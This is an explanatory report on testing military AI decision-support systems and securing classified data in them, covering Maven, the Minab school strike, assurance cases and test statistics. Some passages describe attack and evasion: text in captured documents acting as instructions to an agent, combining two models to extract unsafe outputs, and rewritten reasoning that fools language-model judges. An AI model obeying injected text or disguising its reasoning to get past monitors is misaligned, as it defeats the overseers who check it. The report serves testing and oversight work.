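# Testing military AI decision-support systems and keeping classified data secure in them

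## What these systems do and what has to be assured

A military decision-support system is software that gives a commander or staff information, rankings or options, while a person makes the decision. Some of these systems search intelligence reports and summarise them. Others mark vehicles in satellite images, rank items so that analysts look at the most likely ones first, or draft courses of action for an operation. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects a target and fires by itself. How much the person adds in decision support depends on how much time they have and what they can check, and they can still approve a strike based on a wrong output.

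Armed forces now run many of these tools on classified networks. Even a tool that gives good advice can reveal the classified reports it reads to people who are not authorized to see them.

### Detectors, language models and agents

A narrow tool does one task. An image detector, for example, takes a picture and labels the objects in it, such as trucks and radars, with their positions. Testers can collect images for which they know the right answers, run the detector over them and count hits, misses and false alarms. Military Times, in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), cites US Defense Department data showing that the Maven Smart System, the military's AI targeting and intelligence platform, identifies objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time. This figure means little without details of the kinds of object, the sensors and the weather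 involved. Still, a detector's accuracy is well defined, and a test result stays valid as long as the software and the kind of images it receives stay the same.

A general language model takes in text and produces text, and the same model can summarise a report, translate an intercept, compare two accounts of a convoy and draft an order. No set of test questions covers all of these tasks. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that testing once and deploying for good no longer works because such models do many tasks and change constantly. On a classified network, a copy of a model changes only when someone replaces it, so "constantly" is a bit strong there. But according to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires adopting frontier models within 30 days of release.

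An agent is a language model that works in a loop. Given a goal, it picks a source, sends a query, reads the result and decides what to do next, perhaps over dozens of steps. It may use other software, keep notes between sessions and hand parts of the job to other agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates three levels. The model interprets, reasons and chooses actions. The agent is the model together with its memory, its tools and the program that runs the loop. The deployed system consists of the agents, the operators and the organisation around them.

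Evidence from one level does not automatically carry over to the next. Testing generally relies on a sample of cases that represents the rest, so testers must be able to divide up or otherwise bound what the system might do. This is hard when an agent chooses its own sources. Errors can also carry through later steps, because each output becomes the next input. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, and errors are independent and uncorrected, the whole chain is right only about 60% of the time. An agent that keeps notes is also a slightly different system each week, even if nobody has announced a change. Other faults appear only when several agents and people work together, and these are hard to trace to any one part. According to Richard and colleagues, these problems weaken the assurance case (the structured set of claims, evidence and argument about a system) at the step from test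 results to behaviour in the field.

### The scale of use in 2026

Most of the published figures are American. Palantir, a data-analytics company, builds Maven under a $1.3 billion contract. The platform combines satellite images, drone video, radar and signals intelligence in one interface, and according to Military Times it classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike packages. Anthropic's language model, Claude, ranks the targets inside Maven and drafts a legal justification for each strike. A commander using Maven may therefore see the output of a narrow detector and a general language model on the same screen.

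The United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They also report, from Pentagon data, that the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Military Times, drawing on The Washington Post, instead reports that the software produced hundreds of strike coordinates while US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives a figure of 13,000 targets at one month, rather than 13,000 strikes in 38 days. None of the three accounts gives the share of struck targets that the software had proposed.

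A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. That isn't the time spent thinking about each target, because many reviewers work in parallel and staffs choose fixed sites in advance. *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, from Zee News, relays a Bloomberg investigation in which people familiar with the Pentagon's review said that staffs used to spend hours preparing a proposed target list, and that with Maven much of this work shrank to minutes.

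For everyday staff work, the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used in its own documents since September 2025) has GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its personnel access to commercial language models. The department introduced the platform in December 2025 and made its use mandatory (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*). More than 1.3 million service members, civilians and contractors used it in the first five months and entered tens of millions of prompts, according to the department's announcement as relayed by the Ukrainian news site Babel in *Пентагон уклав угоди з провідними компаніями ШІ*. That averages between eight and 76 prompts per person, so many of them probably used it lightly. The platform offered Google's Gemini before Grok and ChatGPT joined it on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok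 and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

Agent Network, which the department unveiled on 25 June 2026 as the second of seven "pace-setting projects" in its AI strategy, goes further. According to Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into structured options for commanders within seconds. MeriTalk, in *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, adds that the first uses concern military decision-making and "predictive targeting", with people in supervisory roles. The department promised rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight, but outsiders have had little chance to judge how that is going. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations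 of the pace-setting projects and had made no statement on their status by mid-August.

On 1 May 2026 the department also announced agreements with seven companies to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Three days later, Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, added Oracle to the list. The agreements followed a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Tech Portal reported that the department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" and blocked the use of its technology in military contracts. Having several suppliers protects the department against losing any one of them, but it also multiplies the evaluation work, since evaluators can infer very little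 about one company's model from another's results. Kane and Chaudhry complain that the department added neither test infrastructure nor staff to match.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the Iran campaign, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children; Iranian state media reports that 168 children and 14 adults died. Within two weeks, members of Congress asked whether Maven had picked the school as a target, but no official answer is public. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to a July report by the broadcaster KEYT, and O'Connor found them still unreleased on 26 November 2026. The available accounts come from officials, mostly anonymous, who talked to reporters.

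Their accounts agree that the error began in the records. The satellite imagery was seven years old. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, and walls had separated the two by 2017 at the latest. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats this from the Los Angeles Times and adds that the database dates from the 1980s, that staff still fill it largely by hand, and that its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

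Accounts differ more on the part that AI played. In March, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blamed the people who compile target lists, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. He thought AI would probably have avoided this particular mistake, because software that compares old and new images, or even a web search, could have found the school. Bloomberg's September investigation drew on officials closer to the inquiry. According to the Hindustan Times account of it, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault.

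CNN had reported a rather different account in July, which The New Arab relays in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had shown repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". If that platform was Maven, it is odd that staff were also waiting for a warning from Maven. The alerts may have been in other software, or different people may have made different mistakes, but the public record does not show which.

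The better-supported explanation for the school's selection as a target is that software quickly processed an old record and people under time pressure did not check it. No public evidence shows that a model chose the school on its own or invented anything about it. Officials also told Bloomberg, according to Zee News, that no member of the teams responsible for limiting civilian harm had reviewed the site. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with them said they had already found some anomalies. That is encouraging, but nobody can judge how well the functions work without knowing how many stale records they missed and how many false alarms they raised.

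A test of the language model alone would probably have found nothing wrong, because a model that accurately repeated the database entry would have passed. The failure that officials describe lay in a missing link between two databases and in a check that users assumed was being done but that the supplier says it never undertook. Testing therefore has to cover the data, the software and the staff.

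### Who may read what

Governments classify information by the damage its disclosure could do. The United States has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and a reader needs a clearance for the level of the information. Under the need-to-know rule, the reader's duties must also require the information. An officer who plans fuel deliveries, for example, may not read reports on a foreign minister's health, even with a Top Secret clearance.

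Some information is held in a compartment, a named subset that only people approved by an authority can see. Compartments often protect sources, because a report that could only have come from one agent or one tapped cable may reveal that source by its contents alone. The originator of a report can also restrict it by nationality, barring foreign officers, including allies who work in the same headquarters and hold equivalent clearances from their own governments.

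The US Defense Department assigns cloud services Impact Levels according to the sensitivity of the data they may hold, and Level 6 covers Secret. The May agreements name Levels 6 and 7, and Kane and Chaudhry describe them as reaching the department's highest-classification networks. Level 6 approval means the department has accepted that a service may hold Secret data. The approval does not determine who on the network may see which report, and a language model can get that wrong even on an approved service.

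### A question-answering tool on a Secret network

A hypothetical intelligence staff works in a headquarters that includes allied officers. Its Secret network holds 200,000 reports and has 500 users, all cleared for Secret. Some of the reports are in a compartment open to only part of the staff, and others are closed to the allied officers.

The staff wants to ask questions in ordinary language and get answers with sources. A search program finds the passages that seem most relevant to a question and gives them, with the question, to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. This method is called retrieval. The model needs no training on the reports, so the staff can add or remove a report without changing the model. The tool answers one question at a time. If the staff later lets it run its own series of searches, keep notes and consult other systems, it becomes an agent, which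 is harder to test and secure.

A system with 200,000 reports and 500 users has 100 million combinations of report and user, and for each one there is a right answer to whether that user may see that report. Staff cannot check them all by hand, so they have to rely on markings, membership lists and the software that applies them. Any of these may be out of date, as the records on Minab were.

### Wrong advice and disclosed secrets

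In June 2026 the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The table gives the memorandum's definitions of these terms, slightly shortened and reworded, with an example of what each could mean for the staff's tool.

| Property | Definition in NSPM-11 | In the question-answering tool |
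| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | Ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions" | Correct answers, with the right reports cited, to the staff's ordinary questions |
| Robustness | Ability to keep up a "level of performance" as circumstances vary, even in conditions for which nobody intended the system | Answers stay useful when reports arrive as bad scans or rough translations, or concern a region new to the staff |
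| Steerability | Ability to shape a system's internal behavior to pursue given objectives | The staff can get the model to point out that two reports conflict, where it would otherwise pick one |
| Controllability | Ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action | Administrators can trace a bad answer to its source, correct it and switch the tool off |

Reliability and robustness are easy to confuse. A tool that answers 95 of 100 routine questions correctly may be reliable enough for routine work but may still fail in the first week of a war, when reports are hasty and contradictory and some are planted by the enemy. To apply the definitions, someone must also write down what "as required" means and put a number on the "level of performance".

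None of the four properties covers who is entitled to an answer. The White House treats that separately under "AI security", which it defines by the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. Its definition of incident response includes spillage, meaning classified information that ends up on a system or with a person not approved for it. The separation makes sense because wrong advice and disclosure of secrets can each occur without the other. If the tool reports that a bridge is intact when it fell last month, it misleads the analyst but leaks no secret. If it gives an allied officer an accurate summary of a report closed to allies, it discloses a secret even though the advice is excellent. Improving accuracy doesn't prevent such disclosures and can make them worse, because a better summary reveals more.

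Giving accurate answers and protecting classified data can conflict. Suppose an allied officer asks whether his vehicles can cross a bridge, and the only report that the enemy has mined it is closed to allies. Using the report in the answer would disclose it, but without it the tool may conclude from everything else on file that the bridge is safe. The officer could then drive onto a mined bridge even though the access rules worked as intended. The staff could have the tool decline such questions, but the officer can infer from a refusal that there is something about the bridge he is not allowed to know.

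## Writing claims that can be tested

The hypothetical intelligence staff wants its question-answering tool to be "safe and reliable". Nobody can test that, because two people could watch the same trial and disagree about whether the tool passed. Before testing starts, the staff has to replace that phrase with claims that a trial could prove false.

A testable claim states a task, conditions, a measure, a threshold and a confidence level. One for the tool, with invented numbers, could read:

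> When trained staff ask in English about the location and strength of enemy ground units, the tool correctly and completely answers at least 90% of the questions that can be answered from reports the user is allowed to access. The test must show this with 95% confidence.

The task is narrow, so passing gives the staff little evidence of how well the tool summarises political reporting. The conditions are trained users and questions in English. The measure is the share of answers that match a key, which analysts write beforehand from the reports. The claim includes a confidence level because testers can only ask a sample of questions, and a mediocre tool may do well on them by chance. With 95% confidence, a tool whose true rate is below 90% would pass at most one time in 20. A tool therefore has to score above 90% on the sample to pass, by a margin that depends on the number of questions.

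The wording of the measure can decide whether a tool passes. Suppose testers ask 1,000 answerable questions, and the tool declines 500 of them and answers 450 of the rest correctly. It is right on 90% of the questions it attempts but only 45% of all questions. Under the claim above, a declined question is a failure, so this tool fails, though its supplier could truthfully advertise 90%.

The accuracy threshold should be based on the work the tool will support. One way to set it is to give the same questions to analysts who use the existing search software and measure how often they are right. If they answer 80% correctly, a tool that answers 90% correctly is an improvement, provided its mistakes are no harder to spot than theirs.

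### The operating envelope

The operating envelope is the set of tasks, data, users and conditions for which testers have tested a system and a responsible official has approved it. The staff's envelope could cover looking up facts in English-language reports from the last five years and summarising those reports. It could limit use to the 500 cleared users, after they have been trained, and to one named version of the model and of the search program. The staff could exclude recommending targets and judging whether a route is safe.

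Excluding route questions from what the tool answers helps in the case of the mined bridge, where the allied officer who wants to cross isn't allowed to see the only report of the mines. If the tool refers every route question from every user to a duty officer with full access, its refusal no longer reveals that this bridge is unusual. The duty officer can then recommend another crossing without explaining why.

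Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from automated driving, where a manufacturer declares the roads, speeds and weather for which it designed a car. Testers then sample scenarios from those conditions and report how much of the declared range they covered. They warn that the method may not transfer well, because road types and weather are fairly stable, while an enemy can change its behavior. If the enemy renames its units or starts planting reports, the staff's tool is operating outside its declared conditions even though nobody at the headquarters has changed it.

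### An assurance case for the tool

An assurance case consists of claims, the evidence for them, and the argument connecting the two. Richard and colleagues point out that claims without evidence give people unfounded confidence, and that the data from testing don't inform any decision if there are no claims to test. They worry most about cases that have claims and evidence but no sound argument connecting them, because these look complete.

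The table outlines a case for the tool. All the thresholds are invented. "Closed" means the user has no right to read the report.

| Claim | Threshold, at 95% confidence | Evidence | What the argument must establish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Correct, complete answers to at least 90% of questions that the user's own reports can answer | Questions hidden from the developers, with an answer key | The questions resemble those that staff will ask, including in a crisis |
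| Sourcing | At least 98% of factual statements cite a report that supports them and give its date | Analysts open the cited reports and compare | The sample includes long answers and old reports |
| Abstention | The tool admits that it found no answer to at least 95% of questions that the user's own reports cannot answer | Questions about invented units, and about real events after testers remove the relevant reports | Removing reports imitates the real gaps in the files |
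| Disclosure of content | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 questions about closed reports bring out a fact found only there | Test accounts ask about facts that testers have planted in closed reports | Test accounts and planted reports match the real ones in permissions and markings |
| Disclosure of existence | Assessors who see two answers, one produced with closed reports on file and one without, tell them apart in at most 55% of pairs | The same questions, asked before and after testers remove the closed reports | The assessors look for the clues that a curious officer would notice |

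The accuracy claim covers only reports that the user is allowed to read. If analysts wrote the answer key from the whole collection, the tool could score higher by leaking information from the other reports. The sourcing claim includes the report's date because a correct citation can still mislead if the report is old, as the imagery of Minab was.

A single version of the tool, with the same settings throughout, has to meet all five claims. Otherwise, a supplier could tune a separate version for each test and pass them all without having a usable product. For example, a version that declines every request discloses nothing and never invents an answer, and a version that always answers may do well on accuracy.

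If each of the 500 users asks ten questions a day and 2% of the questions touch closed reports, the tool gets 100 such questions a day. A limit of one disclosure in 1,000 would then allow one every ten days. The staff could make a stronger claim about the mechanism, that the search program never gives the model a passage the user isn't allowed to open. Testers can check this in the logs of every test query without interpreting any answers, and a single violation refutes it. However, the argument then depends on the markings and membership lists being right, which the logs can't show.

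Suppose the test accounts make 5,000 attempts to obtain information they aren't permitted to see, and all of them fail. Concluding that real users will also fail assumes that their accounts have the correct permissions. Test accounts are new, but a real account may still have access from its owner's previous post. More questions from the test accounts wouldn't reveal this, so someone has to compare a sample of real accounts with the personnel records.

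Richard and colleagues leave the decision on whether the staff gets the tool to an authority, usually outside the test organisation, that weighs the test results along with operational need, cost and schedule. A commander may accept 85% accuracy in an emergency, but the record should show that the tool missed its threshold, and nobody should lower the threshold afterwards.

### Official guidance, stage by stage

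The two main American documents on testing military AI do not cover generative AI, the kind of model the staff wants to use. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational testing, which examines how a system performs under realistic conditions with its users. The manual took effect on 9 December 2024, and the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, showed no amendments to it in July 2026. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. Yet it also tells testers to plan for hallucinations, which are content a model makes up.

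The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development and leaves the issues specific to generative AI to later releases. The staff can borrow methods from both documents, but following them exactly would not show that the language model had been tested adequately.

The British Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) has a wider reach, applying to all defence projects that include AI. The current edition dates from November 2024, and the ministry has promised a review at least every two years, so one is due by November 2026. In its cover note, the ministry calls the directive an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development.

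The American guidebook recommends involving testers from the start, so that they can check whether a requirement is testable in principle and whether anyone could build a workable test programme for it. The requirement "No user ever learns anything from a closed report" is testable in principle because testers could recognise a violation. No workable programme could test it fully, though, because testers can't try every combination of report and user, let alone every way of phrasing a question.

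In ordinary software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. With machine learning they often can't do this, because the behaviour comes from training rather than from any particular line of code. The British directive therefore requires developers to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the requirement. The requirements must also describe the operating context, including the distributions of the training and test data.

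Under the same section, a project "should" state its performance requirements and measures of acceptable performance. In the directive, "should" marks good practice and "must" marks a duty. A project could therefore describe its operating context in detail, as it must, without ever committing to a pass mark. For a tool that handles classified reports, the staff would do better to treat the pass mark as a duty too.

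**Development.** According to the guidebook, many AI components can no longer be tested comprehensively, because their outputs are unpredictable, can change with small changes in input, and depend on the training data in complicated ways. It recommends evaluating a model continuously as developers refine it. The Department of Defense manual adds rules for separating data. Developers use a training set to teach the model and a validation set to tune it, and they share a test set with the testers. An independent test set shares no items with these three, and the developers never see it. It should contain both familiar and new cases and allow for erroneous inputs.

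Outsiders usually can't tell whether a commercial language model's training data included the test questions. This is less of a problem for the staff, because public training text almost certainly doesn't include the staff's Secret reports. But the people who adjust the search program on the Secret network have seen those reports, so the test questions must be hidden from them too.

The staff bought its model from a supplier and cannot inspect how the supplier trained it. The manual tells test organisations to work with the program manager on contracts that secure access to models, training data and training methods. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* recommends contract clauses that oblige suppliers to share information, and a "system card" on which government and supplier jointly record evidence that the system is safe to deploy. The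 UK's Defence AI Centre has a similar template in its handbook for practitioners. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* says the handbook pairs cards for individual models with a card for the whole system, because a model's card alone doesn't show enough of the risks. Much of the staff's disclosure risk comes from permissions, which a model card would not cover.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has test strategy frameworks with four focus areas, including systems integration and the fit between people and systems. Richard and colleagues cite its April 2024 systems integration framework to support their point about untraceable faults. Under the manual, testers must evaluate the model together with the other components and the human team, and consider what happens when engineers compress a model to fit different hardware. The staff may need a compressed model if its classified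 servers are smaller than the supplier's, and a test of the full-sized model would not cover it. A separate manual, the Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103 Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), has governed cyber testing during development since February 2026.

**Operational testing.** The manual requires testers to define the "operational space", collect evidence and develop a rationale for the system's performance across all of it. This amounts to an assurance case, though the manual doesn't call it one. Testers must also measure how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it is outside its operating envelope. The manual sets no pass marks, but it does require a plan for monitoring the system after fielding and criteria for retesting it.

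### Eight assumptions behind established tests

If the staff turns its tool into an agent, which chooses its own steps, the case above needs more work. Richard and colleagues examined what established test methods assume about the system under test. They collected 26 documents, mainly from defence ministries, test agencies and advisory bodies in the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 practices. They counted a practice only if the source made clear what testers examine, at which stage and against what criterion. They recorded an assumption only if the method's description stated or directly implied it. They used a dozen interviews with specialists, chosen through personal contacts, to help interpret the results.

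They settled on eight assumptions and argue that agents weaken all of them. The examples in the table's last column apply the assumptions to the staff's tool.

| Established methods assume that ... | Why an agent weakens this | If the staff's tool became an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| behaviour falls into classes, and one case can stand for its class | It builds its own sequence of steps, so similar requests can lead to very different actions | One question about a bridge ends after a single search, another in a request for drone imagery |
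| testers can specify the inputs | It picks its sources as it runs, and text in them may act as an instruction | It reads a captured document that no tester has seen |
| connections to other systems stay as they were in testing | Tools, databases and further agents can join after approval | Someone links it to the logistics database in its third month |
| repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small variations grow | Two analysts ask the same question and get different unit locations |
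| results hold until someone declares a change | Its memory alters its behaviour while the software version stays the same | Notes on last week's false report affect this week's answers |
| the objective stays the same | It breaks goals into smaller ones and changes their order | Its task is to watch a river crossing, but it drifts into following a convoy |
| parts behave in the assembly as they did alone | Agents pass each other free text that no specification covers | One agent drops the word "possible" and the next treats a rumour as fact |
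| a person can understand the system and step in | It acts fast, changes over time and delegates work | An analyst has 40 searches to check before the morning briefing |

The review covers only agents, so it excludes generative AI that answers a single question and retains nothing, which is how the staff's tool works now. The American manual doesn't cover the tool either, because the tool is generative. Even so, some of the assumptions are doubtful for it. For example, testers can't specify its inputs completely, because new reports arrive every day.

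### A command scenario

In one of the review's five invented scenarios, an agent tracks the readiness of units across a theatre of war and proposes new tasks for them. One proposal would move a maintenance unit from one support area to another. Another would reassign the main attack's screening unit one hour before the attack begins, leaving the attacking force unprotected when it is most vulnerable.

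Testers often save effort through equivalence partitioning, which means sorting cases into classes in which the system should behave alike and trying one case from each. Both proposals reassign a unit, so they fall into the same class. If the tester picks the maintenance unit, the agent does well, the whole class passes, and nobody examines the dangerous proposal. A full list of units and data feeds doesn't help either, because the danger comes from the combination of a unit, a task and a time.

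Richard and colleagues conclude that testers need a clear definition of what the agent is authorized to propose. For example, a rule might be that no unit supporting an attack may change tasks in the six hours before it without the commander's approval. If the database holds the current attack plan, software can check each proposal against this rule before the proposal takes effect. The tester can then focus on whether the check works instead of having to imagine every bad reassignment.

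Supervision is also a problem in this scenario. An officer has to review as many proposals as the agent produces, so each one gets the least time when the battle is busiest. A high approval rate could mean that the proposals are good or that officers have stopped reading them. The authors therefore want a record of rejected proposals and the reasons for rejection.

### What the review can support

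The scenario shows how a sound method could mislead a tester, but not how often that happens. The paper includes no tests of agents. It infers the strain on each assumption from descriptions of agents and test methods, and it relies on public documents, so classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps. The 240 practices firmly support its account of what the methods assume, but how badly real agents violate those assumptions is much less certain.

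Some experiments from outside the military support the same conclusion. Richard and colleagues cite Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), who showed that an attacker could get unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models that each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. This supports the worry about assembled parts, although the attacker combined the models specifically to get unsafe outputs, and a headquarters would not set up its agents that way. Richard and colleagues also cite Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), who say that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents are smaller than the normal variation between runs. A tester who compared two such designs with one run each would mostly be measuring noise.

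The paper concludes that the public record does not support broad claims about how an agent system behaves, but that narrower claims remain possible if the methods for testing them mature. It proposes ten narrower claims. Some concern what testers can specify in advance: that the agent has a limited role, that testers can recognise a bad plan even when the final answer looks fine, and that software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen. Others concern change over time, such as whether testers can tell real drift from ordinary variation and whether a correction reaches every place where the agent stored the error. The rest concern groups of agents. None covers human supervision, which needs experiments with operators and a stable baseline for comparison.

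Several of the methods are not ready. Testers who judge an agent's path as well as its answer have to read long records of searches and intermediate steps, so developers have tried using language models as judges. Khalifa and colleagues (2026), cited in the review, found that rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues therefore consider such judges better suited to exploring and sorting test records than to certifying a system. Rules that software can check in a log are more reliable, but they only work for behaviour that can be specified precisely.

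The claim that the staff's agent "gives commanders dependable intelligence" is too broad to support. A narrower claim might cover only requests for the last reported location of a listed unit, with access to three named databases and an empty memory at the start. The agent would have to name the same location in at least 95% of repeated runs and send no query outside those databases. Testers can measure consistency with repeated runs and check the logs for forbidden queries. The staff would still need the accuracy claim, because an agent can be consistently wrong. Starting with an empty memory keeps the test conditions close to actual use, but the agent can no longer build on what it learned the day before, and that ability may be why the staff wanted an agent.

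## Measuring accuracy and reliability

The intelligence staff's assurance case sets thresholds such as 90% correct answers and fewer than one disclosure in 1,000 attempts. To test whether the system meets these thresholds, the staff has to decide how many questions to ask, where to get them and how to score the answers. This scoring only works for questions that have a right answer. Questions about which course of action to take often have none, so testers have to study the system's advice together with the people who use it.

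### How many questions a claim needs

In the simplest test, the tool passes only if it makes no mistakes. Suppose the staff wants to show a reliability of R, meaning that the tool handles a share R of questions correctly. If the questions are independent of each other, a tool with exactly this reliability gets through n of them without a failure with probability Rⁿ. For a confidence level C, this probability must not exceed 1 − C, or inadequate tools would pass too often. Setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives:

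n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To demonstrate 99% reliability at 95% confidence, the tool must answer 299 questions without a failure, since ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) is 298.1. Each additional nine in the reliability figure, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, multiplies the number of questions by about ten.

| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Questions needed with no failures | Questions needed with at most one failure |
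| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A test that permits no failures can reject good tools. A tool with a true reliability of 99.9% fails on a tenth as many questions as the 99% requirement permits, yet it would fail the 299-question test about 26% of the time. Testers can permit a failure or two if they ask more questions, but they must set the number of questions and the number of permitted failures beforehand. They also must not let a supplier retake the test until its tool passes, because a tool with a reliability of exactly 99% passes only 5% of the time but would more likely than not pass at least once in 14 attempts, even with new questions each time.

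By the same formula, if a tool answers n questions without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from ln(0.05), which is about −3. If test accounts make 5,000 attempts to access closed reports and all of them fail, the rule puts the disclosure rate below 0.06%. At that upper limit, a system handling 100 questions a day that touch closed reports would still disclose something about every 17 days.

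The staff expects some wrong answers when testing the accuracy claim, so it needs a pass mark. To show 90% accuracy on a 300-question test, the tool must get at least 279 answers right, or 93%. A tool whose actual accuracy is 92% meets the requirement but would pass this test only about 30% of the time. With 1,000 questions, the pass mark drops to 91.6%, or 916 right answers, and the same tool would pass about 70% of the time. A small test therefore mostly disadvantages tools that are slightly better than required, which gives their suppliers a reason to pay for a larger one.

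### Questions that resemble real use

All of these numbers depend on the test questions being a random sample of what the staff will ask. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) uses the term "operational profile" for the kinds of demands a system receives in use and how often each occurs. GPT-4o, for example, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a staff's questions resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second, the model is right about 87% of the time. If another staff's questions have the reverse proportions, the same model is right about 59% of the time.

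Testers often prefer difficult questions because these expose faults that developers can fix. Such tests don't measure how often users will run into those faults, so a long list of corrected faults is poor evidence of reliability. Zhao recalls an IBM study in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents one failure in 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten.

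The staff could record the questions that analysts put to the existing search software over several months and draw a random sample for the test. Few rare but serious questions would appear in the sample, so testers would add more and then weight the results to match real use. If questions about air defences make up 2% of real use but 20% of the test, they should count for 2% of the overall score. The log would also miss tasks that analysts know the old software can't do, such as comparing two reports. A few weeks of supervised trial use would show what analysts ask when the software can do these tasks.

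### Questions drawn from the same reports

Suppose testers write 300 questions from 30 reports, ten from each. If one report is a bad scan that the search program can't read, the tool may fail all ten questions about it. The correlation between outcomes measures this. At 0, the result of one question reveals nothing about the others from the same report, and at 1 all ten succeed or fail together. With m questions per report and a correlation of ρ, the effective number of questions is:

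n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, the 300 questions carry the weight of 300 / 3.7, or about 81. A flawless result then bounds the failure rate at about 3.7%, where 300 independent questions would have bounded it at 1%. The testers thought they had shown 99% reliability and have shown roughly 96%. (The formula strictly concerns the precision of an average, so for a test without failures it is an approximation.)

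Adding more questions about the same 30 reports barely improves the accuracy estimate. No matter how many are added, the estimate would never be more precise than one based on 100 independent questions. Two questions from each of 195 reports, 390 in total, would give an estimate as precise as one based on 300 independent questions.

Testers can't calculate the correlation from a test with no failures, so they have to estimate it from an earlier trial that had some, or guess cautiously. Besides shared reports, questions can be linked by shared users, earlier turns in a conversation and a shared snapshot of the stored documents, according to Zhao, who warns that 2,000 answers can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials. A supplier who advertises a test of 100,000 questions should be able to say how many documents the questions came from.

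### Mistakes in the answer key and the scoring

When the answer key is wrong, a correct answer counts as a failure. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a widely used customer-service benchmark because another team had found errors in them. Removing these tasks significantly raised accuracy for the models they tested.

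Developers often leave the scoring to a second language model. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for invented content, reports that in a sample, 97.2% of the automatically written answer keys were correct, and the model that acted as judge classified answers correctly 95.56% of the time. The judge is accurate enough for its purpose, ranking models whose error rates differ by tens of percentage points, but not for testing a claim of 99% accuracy. If such a judge is equally likely to misclassify right and wrong answers, a tool that is right 99% of the time scores below 95%.

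In disclosure tests, a judge that overlooks leaks is the greater danger. If it misses half of them, a clean result on 2,995 questions supports a bound on the leak rate of about two in 1,000, twice the staff's limit. Testers can measure the miss rate by including answers with known leaks. Zhao points out that several judges that agree may share a blind spot, so people who know the right result have to check some of the answers.

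### False alarms when relevant items are rare

Many decision-support systems sort material for analysts instead of answering questions. Suppose the staff adds a filter that flags incoming reports about planned attacks. It flags 95% of relevant reports (its sensitivity) and leaves alone 95% of irrelevant ones (its specificity). Of 10,000 incoming reports, 1% are relevant.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
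| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
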